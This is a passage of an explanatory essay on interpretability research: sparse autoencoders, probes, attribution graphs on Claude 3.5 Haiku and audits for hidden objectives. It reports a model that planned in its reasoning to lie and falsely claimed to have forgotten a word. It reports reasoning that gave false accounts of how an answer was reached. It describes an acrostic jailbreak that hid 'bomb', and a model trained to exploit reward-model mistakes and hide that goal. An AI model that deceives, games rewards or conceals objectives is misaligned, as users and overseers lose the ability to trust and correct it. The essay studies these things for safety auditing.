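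Other features had closer precedents. The best known, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, was active on descriptions of it in Chinese, Russian and Greek and on photographs, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Clamping the feature at ten times its highest normal value made Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. But CLIP already had neurons that connected pictures with written words, and it recognised San Francisco although it had no neuron for the city. In Sonnet, the smallest dictionary had one San Francisco feature, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. The autoencoder may simply have found the type of feature that OpenAI's researchers suspected CLIP had but could not isolate.

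A third group of features concerned secrecy, flattery, manipulation and AI systems that escape human control. When the researchers clamped the secrecy feature at five times its maximum activation, Sonnet planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, they asked Sonnet to forget a word. It claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in its input. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active, and when they raised it to twice its maximum, Sonnet stated the word and admitted that it could not forget it.

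These experiments show that the features can affect what the model writes, but not that Sonnet normally lies or plans to escape control. A model needs some representation of betrayal to follow a story about it, and these tests set the features to values far above any that occur in normal use. Anthropic's researchers made the same point and added that none of their results showed that a feature was useful for safety. They were equally cautious about the finding that questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for robots, ghosts and people who say they are fine without meaning it. Sonnet might use such features to explain that it has no emotions.

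*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows that sparse autoencoders work on a production model, which many researchers had doubted, and that such a model contains features too abstract for the smallest models. The comparison with a one-layer model does not show how large a model must be to have a feature for faulty code.

Some features were steps in a calculation. When Sonnet was asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, its features for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles, California and capitals were active, and removing any of them made the answer "Sacramento" less likely. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, so a researcher who only read down the list of active features would probably have missed it. The team called this example somewhat cherry-picked.

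### Plain probes did better

Researchers could already find meaningful directions with probes and steer models with vectors made from a few examples. Anthropic's team compared its features with this simpler approach in a few cases. They took the prompts they had used to find a feature and subtracted the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and most did not steer the model as expected. But the test used only a handful of examples for each direction, far fewer than probes normally use.

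Tests with more data favoured probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on autoencoder features and on ordinary activations, in conditions where they expected features to help, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The features gave no consistent advantage. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but their project summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that promising early advantages repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method to compare with.

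Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task that mattered in practice and on which they thought autoencoders might have an advantage. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's refusals. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They reasoned that a probe using only a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns and so would cope better with unfamiliar requests.

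| Input to the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| All the model's activations | Nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests |
| One autoencoder feature | Failed to fit even the training examples |
| About 20 features | Worked on familiar requests, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| The autoencoder's reconstruction | Clearly worse than the original activations on unfamiliar requests |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap, so the features were still not the best choice for this task. The last row of the table suggests that the reconstruction had lost information the probe needed. The researchers could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a feature for harmful intent or the model had no such feature, in which case the ordinary probe was combining many other features.

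The autoencoder did help the team prepare the test. Its features showed that the harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, for example with brackets at the end, and a probe could have used these differences instead of the content. The team removed them before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probes benefited too. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found such accidental patterns equally well without autoencoders.

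Google DeepMind's team, which had been among the largest investors in this method, decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues explained that their own result would not have justified this on its own. Other groups had also reported failures in steering models and in making them unlearn dangerous knowledge, and there were few clear successes. The team thought that autoencoders were still useful for exploring strange behaviour, but that the field as a whole had put too much into them.

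Later in 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also criticised itself for spending much of 2024 trying to lower the reconstruction error at a given number of active features without knowing what a lower error would let anyone do. The paper also cited Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the steering vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Anthropic had found almost the opposite with Claude 3 Sonnet, where vectors made from a few examples mostly failed. Two sets of case studies on different models are not enough to establish which method is better in general, but they show that the early advantage of autoencoders was not reliable.

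### Do the features belong to the model?

A second group of tests checked whether autoencoders find features that the model really uses. If they do, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. The same problem appeared in three models and with several types of autoencoder. TopK autoencoders, which reconstruct activations better, were less consistent than the original kind.

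Bricken and colleagues had been more optimistic. They had trained two one-layer transformers and matched each feature of one with the most similar feature of the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Half the features therefore had no match above 0.72, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Bricken and colleagues also used a much smaller dictionary, and larger dictionaries offer more ways to divide up the same material. One autoencoder might split San Francisco by neighbourhood and another by type of landmark, and both could reconstruct the activations equally well. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that an autoencoder can work well even if another training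 run would not reproduce its features.

The features may also reflect the text more than the model. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the weights of their transformer and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure.

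The usual automatic scores for features do not show whether the model learned them. To produce the scores, a language model describes each feature and then predicts from the description where the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores do not distinguish trained networks from random ones. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so it can have a feature that responds to every "file", which is easy to describe. A high score therefore shows only that a feature is simple. Experiments in which researchers changed a feature and the output changed to match are better evidence, but they exist for far fewer features.

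### Things nobody thought to look for

Most of the negative results come from tasks that suit probes, where researchers already knew what they wanted to find and could label examples of it. *Position* argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown features instead. Google DeepMind's team largely agreed. It listed several discoveries that autoencoders had contributed to, including that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and recommended building a labelled dataset whenever researchers have something specific to study.

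No researcher would have trained a probe for the base64 feature, since that would have meant collecting encoded strings that decode to readable text. Anthropic's team likewise said it might not have predicted the feature for internal conflict.

A network trained on the board game Othello shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for directions representing whether a square holds a black or a white piece, and simple probes did badly. Nanda and colleagues then found that the network represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and simple probes for that worked well. An autoencoder would not have depended on the earlier, wrong assumption. But when Robert Aizi trained autoencoders on such a network in 2024, they found only 9 of the 180 features that describe the board. Autoencoders can therefore miss features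 too, and without a known answer like the Othello board, researchers can't tell how many.

### Back to image classifiers and to neurons

Sparse autoencoders were first used on images, so researchers could have tried them on image classifiers long before 2023. Coates and Ng had used the same kind of sparsity penalty nine years before Olah's team reported having no way to separate the features mixed together in InceptionV1's neurons. The 2024 study of the missing curve detectors finally applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, and it also separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

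Researchers therefore did not need language models to develop sparse autoencoders, or to show that the method can separate the different meanings mixed in one neuron. They wanted the method because so few neurons in language models seemed to have a single meaning. Applying it to language models also revealed abstract features, such as one for faulty code, that made the results interesting to people outside the field.

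In November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, questioned whether neurons had been such a poor unit of analysis. The group included Nick Cammarata, who had led the work on curve detectors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. On each input, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in its expert layers, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then sorted the remaining strong activations by their role in the model, tracing which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated.

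AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

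These results don't necessarily contradict the median score of 0 that Jermyn gave to neurons in 2023, because the two studies addressed different questions. Bricken and colleagues sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, because they had seen many neurons that seemed to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations, citing the finding that weak ones have little effect on the model. They also count a neuron as having one role if its effects fit together, even when the texts that activate it seem unrelated. That standard is reasonable for explaining what a model does, but it counts some neurons as interpretable that earlier researchers would have called polysemantic. Distinguishing text that strongly activates a neuron from random text is also a fairly easy test.

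Model size may also matter, because a model with far more neurons than the 512 in the one-layer transformer has less need to represent several features with each neuron. If the result holds for other models, researchers could study MLP layers without first training a dictionary whose features change from one run to the next. Autoencoders would still be useful in the residual stream, where there is no reason to expect individual entries to be meaningful.

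## Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of a model's active features but doesn't show which features caused which others. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing those connections. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each feature influenced other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained and tested the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024.

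### Replacing the MLP layers with features

MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing how one feature affects another. A feature from a sparse autoencoder usually combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so its effect on later features depends on what else is active. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this with transcoders, which are trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features. A transcoder can replace the layer, so researchers can trace influence from one feature to the next without going through the neurons.

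In an ordinary transcoder, each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt about Copenhagen this way, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If xₙ is the stream that MLP layer n reads, the features at that layer have the activations

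aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙxₙ),

and the predicted output of the MLP layer is

ŷₙ = D₁ₙa₁ + D₂ₙa₂ + … + Dₙₙaₙ.

The matrix Eₙ detects features, Dₖₙ determines what the features of layer k write to layer n, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. As with sparse autoencoders, training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features. On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer version shortened the average path between the prompt and the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

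The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. Training such transcoders takes a lot of compute; Ameisen and colleagues estimated that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

### From features to a graph

The researchers replaced all the MLP layers with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so they made a corrected version for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention weights, the factors it uses to rescale activations before each layer, and the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They held all of these fixed in the corrected version, so its output exactly matches the original's. The differences appear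 in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold. The influence of a feature s on a later feature t is therefore a product:

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t).

Here aₛ is the activation of s. The residual stream and the fixed attention carry forward the directions that s writes, and the weight w measures how well the results match the direction that t reads. All the influences on t add up to its activation before the threshold. The table shows invented numbers for a feature that makes a model output "Austin".

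| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |

The total is 4.0. If a researcher sets "Texas" to −4 and leaves the other sources unchanged, the total falls to 0 and "say Austin" becomes inactive.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning keeps the nodes that most influence the output, and typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes but only a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group those that play the same role in the prompt. They do the grouping by hand because no automatic method worked well enough.

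A graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output in a different way from Haiku. The last step is therefore to change groups of features in Haiku itself and compare the results with the graph's predictions. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these results. Some agreement is still guaranteed, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. They therefore considered changes in Haiku's output the most important evidence.

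### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state first or memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that make the model name a capital. This group and the Texas features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph has direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin".

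The researchers first suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that weren't capitals.

They then asked the same question about Oakland and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and the graph had predicted a specific new answer. Swapping in places that weren't US states also worked, but sometimes only with a stronger intervention. The team suggested that such places fit less naturally into the circuit.

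In the earlier Kobe Bryant example from Claude 3 Sonnet, removing any of several features made "Sacramento" less likely. The Dallas graph also shows how such features connect to each other.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used an attribution graph to trace the causes of "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku wrote any of the line. The researchers had expected Haiku to write most of the line and find a rhyme at the end.

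When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit". They also added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 random poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. For instance, a line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the original couplet, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break, so the features weren't simply pushing the word into the text wherever they were active.

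The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them led Haiku to write a different word that suited "habit". However, the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. Haiku may not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

### Adding 36 and 59

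When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some of its features compute the approximate size of the answer and others compute its last digit. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these two sum features give 95. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer to 98 but left the estimate of its size mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers did not affect the last-digit computation.

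The graph includes "lookup table" features, which respond to particular combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explained why Haiku needs something of this kind. Before its threshold, a feature adds an amount for the first number, u, to an amount for the second, v. For any such feature,

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

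Suppose a feature responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. Both brackets on the left are then above zero, so at least one bracket on the right must be too, and the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. A feature that responds to every pair that sums to 5 and to no other pair therefore can't be computed in one step and needs intermediate features.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in many texts without an addition sign. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. The correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995, which ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998.

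Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which separate neurons each narrow down the answer. In work concurrent with Anthropic's, Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that language models use a version of the clock algorithm from the small networks. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic thought their own features were approximate and exact versions of that algorithm, although some, such as those for answers starting with a particular digit, did not fit it. They also showed how the heuristics feed into one another.

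When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure. The explanation probably comes from human explanations in the training data, which Haiku learned to imitate separately from learning to add.

### Known and unknown names

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could not find a record of him. But when given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". Training as an assistant had evidently taught it to decline such questions, and Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know how.

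"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that are activated by features present in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so Haiku tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that tendency. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and it answers "Basketball".

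When the researchers activated the known-name and known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The other interventions needed activations well above normal, and the team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

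The same features helped explain why Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. Some of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to name a paper. The mistake probably occurred because the familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features even though Haiku lacked the answer.

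### Reasoning that starts from the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before answering. By changing a prompt or the written reasoning and observing the effects, earlier studies had shown that this text often doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In one of the three cases Lindsey and colleagues compared, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as it had written. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of any calculation, though the team could not rule out one that its method had missed.

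In the third case, the problem was to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this number came from dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8.

The researchers also changed the answer that the user suggested. Haiku's reasoning about the cosine consistently arrived at the new suggestion, while it still got the square root right. Anyone could run this second test without looking inside the model, and it already shows that the suggestion determines the result. The graph adds the steps between the suggestion and the result, but it doesn't explain why Haiku relied on the hint, which probably depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the example was somewhat artificial and that they had started with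 a clear idea of what they would find.

### How much the graphs leave out

These examples are all successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they thought they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model for an 18-layer research model, not for Haiku. Without corrections, it had the same most likely next token as the original in about 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions. But Barez and colleagues point out that the test used short texts like those in the transcoder's training data, and that agreement could be lower on unusual texts.

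The corrections make the outputs match, but they move whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct into the error nodes. In one test, the researchers scrambled the letters of a request for malicious software. Haiku refused the request, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues also removed features from the original model and found a correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graph's predictions. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, the results were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers, so short connections in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

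*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that, in a toy model with a known circuit, a cross-layer transcoder could rewrite a calculation with several steps as a sum of one-step calculations. The transcoder gave the right outputs but hid the real calculation, and the usual penalty for active features encouraged this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. In the Dallas example, this gives more reason to doubt the shortcut than the two-step route, because the error hides intermediate steps and the swap from Texas to California independently supports the intermediate step.

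Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They could calculate prompt-independent weights between features, but because millions of features share the residual stream, many of these weights connect features that are never active together. Addition was an exception because the team could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For most other behaviours, researchers can't yet combine the graphs into a general map of the model.

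### Explaining where a model attends

The most serious omission was attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph showed only that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally". In 2021, researchers had already explained how induction heads in two-layer models find the right word. Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method could be seen as a kind of regression in this respect.

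Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. A head's score for attending from token i to token j is xᵢᵀ M xⱼ. If each x is a sum of feature directions d multiplied by their activations f, the score becomes

score(i, j) = Σᵣ Σₛ fᵣ(i) fₛ(j) (dᵣᵀ M dₛ) + terms for biases and errors.

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at each token, raises or lowers the score. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match at "Sally", Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The heads that copied information from "Aunt" to "Sally" matched first names with the titles before them.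 Heads in a large model therefore seem to combine the literal matching seen in two-layer models with matching by meaning, although Kamath and colleagues didn't examine the role of word order.

The researchers also studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Certain heads attended to the option that activated a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option changed Haiku's choice. To follow individual heads, they used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so influences through MLP layers are no longer exactly linear and may hold only for the prompt studied.

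The method also worked on a larger set of prompts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary experiments with 129 questions that each offered two answers. Haiku answered all of them correctly, but when the user first stated a harmful purpose, it got only 48.1% right. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so Haiku usually still represented which answer was correct. A feature associated with refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted with features for harmful phrases, which reduced attention to the right option. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. The version of the model without assistant training did not have this problem.

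Researchers outside Anthropic have worked on the same gap. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identified the signals that one part of a model writes and that determine where an attention head attends. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to split a head's matching process into interpretable parts.

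### From language models to images and proteins

A group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode has published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, and open-source software can produce the graphs. But Barez and colleagues found few studies that used cross-layer transcoders to learn something new about a model, which they attributed to the cost and difficulty of training them. One of the clearer uses is in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026), which applies the transcoders to ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, and recovers 82–89% of its performance.

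Kim, Kim and colleagues brought the general approach back to images in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). A vision transformer cuts an image into hundreds of patches and treats them as tokens, so a graph of every connection between them would be too large to read. They used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, as Kamath and colleagues had done, and averaged each feature's activation over all the patches. They also left out attention, so their circuits show which features lead to which others but not how the model moves information between patches.

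The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand across three models, then traced how one model recognises a Granny Smith apple. Features for the colour green dominate the first six layers, then features for round shapes, and later features for round fruit. After that, a feature for Granny Smith apples combines the colour and the shape. On 1,500 photographs, circuits of features kept 94% of this model's score for the correct class, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Circuits of neurons kept 61%, and randomly chosen features kept 30%.

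The vision transformer also had curve detectors for every orientation. As in InceptionV1, they were built from line detectors, which were built from detectors of colour contrast. The two networks have very different designs, so this similarity supports the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different networks.

Kim and colleagues also used the circuits to find and remove misleading features for seven kinds of object, with one image for each. For example, photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the model had learned to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. Removing these features raised the model's score for distinguishing the real object from the misleading feature alone from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Overall accuracy barely changed. A method that analyses all the training images for each class scored 0.917.

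### Older ways of tracing influence

Most parts of the method clearly build on earlier work. Olah's team had traced circuits in InceptionV1 by examining the weights between neurons. Anthropic's graphs also trace circuits, but they use learned features in place of neurons, and each graph depends on the attention pattern of one prompt. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had introduced the idea of holding attention fixed.

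Attribution graphs also draw on methods that produce saliency maps. In 2015 Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an image classifier's score for a class among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues extended it in 2023 to show which internal concepts the shares pass through. Another common method multiplies each input by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the input would change the output. The weight of an edge in an attribution graph is the same kind of product. It multiplies one feature's activation by the gradient of another feature's total input with respect to that activation. In an ordinary network, a gradient is accurate only for small changes. Anthropic's team held the non-linear parts fixed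 so that the products add up exactly to the total input they explain.

In 2024, Dunefsky et al. and Xuyang Ge et al. separately used transcoders to make graphs for individual prompts. Ameisen et al. improved this method by adding error nodes, better pruning, an interactive display, and features that write to several layers. These changes made it possible to trace circuits in a production model without choosing the intermediate steps beforehand.

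### Which of the findings were new

The Dallas result mostly confirmed earlier work. Several groups had found evidence that language models sometimes, but not always, recall facts in two steps. Others had shown that a model can fail two-step questions when it completes the first step too late, after the layers that could have carried out the second. Javier Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names, and had changed those features to cause refusals and invented answers. Lindsey and colleagues added an account of what activates these features and how they affect the response.

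The finding about rhymes has a better claim to be new. Researchers had shown that simple probes can sometimes predict a model's later words from its current activations, and that line breaks between paragraphs contain information about the topics to come. Erik Jenner and colleagues had found that a chess-playing network represents future moves that influence its current one. But the rhyme experiments showed that a language model represented two specific alternatives, and that changing one of them altered the whole line. A probe for "rabbit" at the line break could have detected the planned word, but someone would have had to think of looking there, and Anthropic's own team had expected the model to improvise.

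Another surprise came from a prompt that got around Haiku's safety training by hiding the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. In the graph, separate features produced the letters, and nothing represented the whole word until Haiku had written it. Haiku then began to comply and refused only when it started a new sentence. The team predicted that banning punctuation would delay the refusal, and the prompt did become somewhat more effective when they tried this.

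Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Translations of the same text shared more features in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages used different scripts. There is less evidence on how planning depends on model size. An earlier study found no sign of planning in small models and only tentative signs that larger ones look further ahead, and Lindsey and colleagues listed how planning develops as an open question.

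## Audits for hidden objectives and for awareness of being tested

An attribution graph explains one response at a time. Before a company releases a model, it also needs to know whether the model has learned something harmful that ordinary tests miss. Olah's team had in mind using interpretability to audit models for this before it published its first work on circuits. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), another researcher's interpretation of conversations with Olah, puts these audits first among four ways interpretability could make AI safer. If an audit shows that a model has learned the wrong thing, its developers can discard it and train another.

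### A planted fault in an image classifier

Olah's team measured its progress with what it called the auditing game. One researcher altered an image classifier, perhaps so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher had to work out what had changed, using only interpretability tools. The second researcher was not allowed to look at pictures the network got wrong, because seeing a few could have let them guess the answer without understanding the network.

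Olah wanted tools that would find such faults reliably rather than by chance. He expected audits to work as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools, which an image classifier could not do. His team was also developing "model diffing", a systematic way to find which concepts differ between two networks.

### A language model with a secret

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a similar game with a language model. The planted fault came from the way companies train assistants. A second model, called a reward model, learns to imitate human judgements. It scores the assistant's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant that learned to exploit those mistakes would get high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

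The organisers invented 52 such mistakes. According to one, reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. The organisers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented all 52 as facts, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. Only the information about reward models in the documents connected these behaviours, so the organisers concluded that the model now had a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. At first the model readily disclosed this objective, so they also trained it to conceal it.

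Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the organisers had trained it. Their access to the model varied, and three also received a sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the odd behaviours. The team had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

| What the teams tried | What they found |
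|---|---|
| Chatting with the model | Many odd habits, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, with vague excuses |
| Asking it to rate its own character | It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear |
| Writing the start of its answer for it | It sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models |
| Examining sparse autoencoder features | Descriptions of its habits activated features for mistakes by reward models |

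Three teams found the right cause and identified the 52 mistakes. The team without training data failed. One failure is weak evidence that access to the data mattered, particularly as access to the model varied too, but how the other teams succeeded also suggests that it did. Each found the small set of documents about reward models, and could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model to recite it. Anthropic warned that a real fault might not come with a few documents that fully explain it.

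The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active autoencoder features until it found one that responded to text about reward models' mistakes. The organisers later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence worked equally well. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team praised the study but doubted for this reason that the same approach would work on a real hidden goal.

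The autoencoder did better on a harder test, in which an auditor would know only that the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text turned up only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote its recipe represented reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The organisers already knew the answer when they made this comparison, so it shows what the autoencoder can do, but not that auditors would have solved the case with it.

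The fault in the image game was a rule linking certain pictures to a label. In the 2025 game, the teams had to find one reason behind dozens of unrelated habits, in a model trained not to disclose it. Because the model used language, the auditors also had methods that Olah's team could not have used. One was to write the beginning of the model's answer, and another was to let the model write both sides of a conversation. Neither involves looking inside the network. In the second method, the model's secrecy training applied to the assistant's side, and the user messages it wrote sometimes included the right question about the assistant's motives.

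### From word arithmetic to steering vectors

Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers audited a model in which nobody had planted a fault. They relied largely on steering vectors, which have a long history. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the vectors that a recurrent language model had learned for words, and found that

vector("king") − vector("man") + vector("woman")

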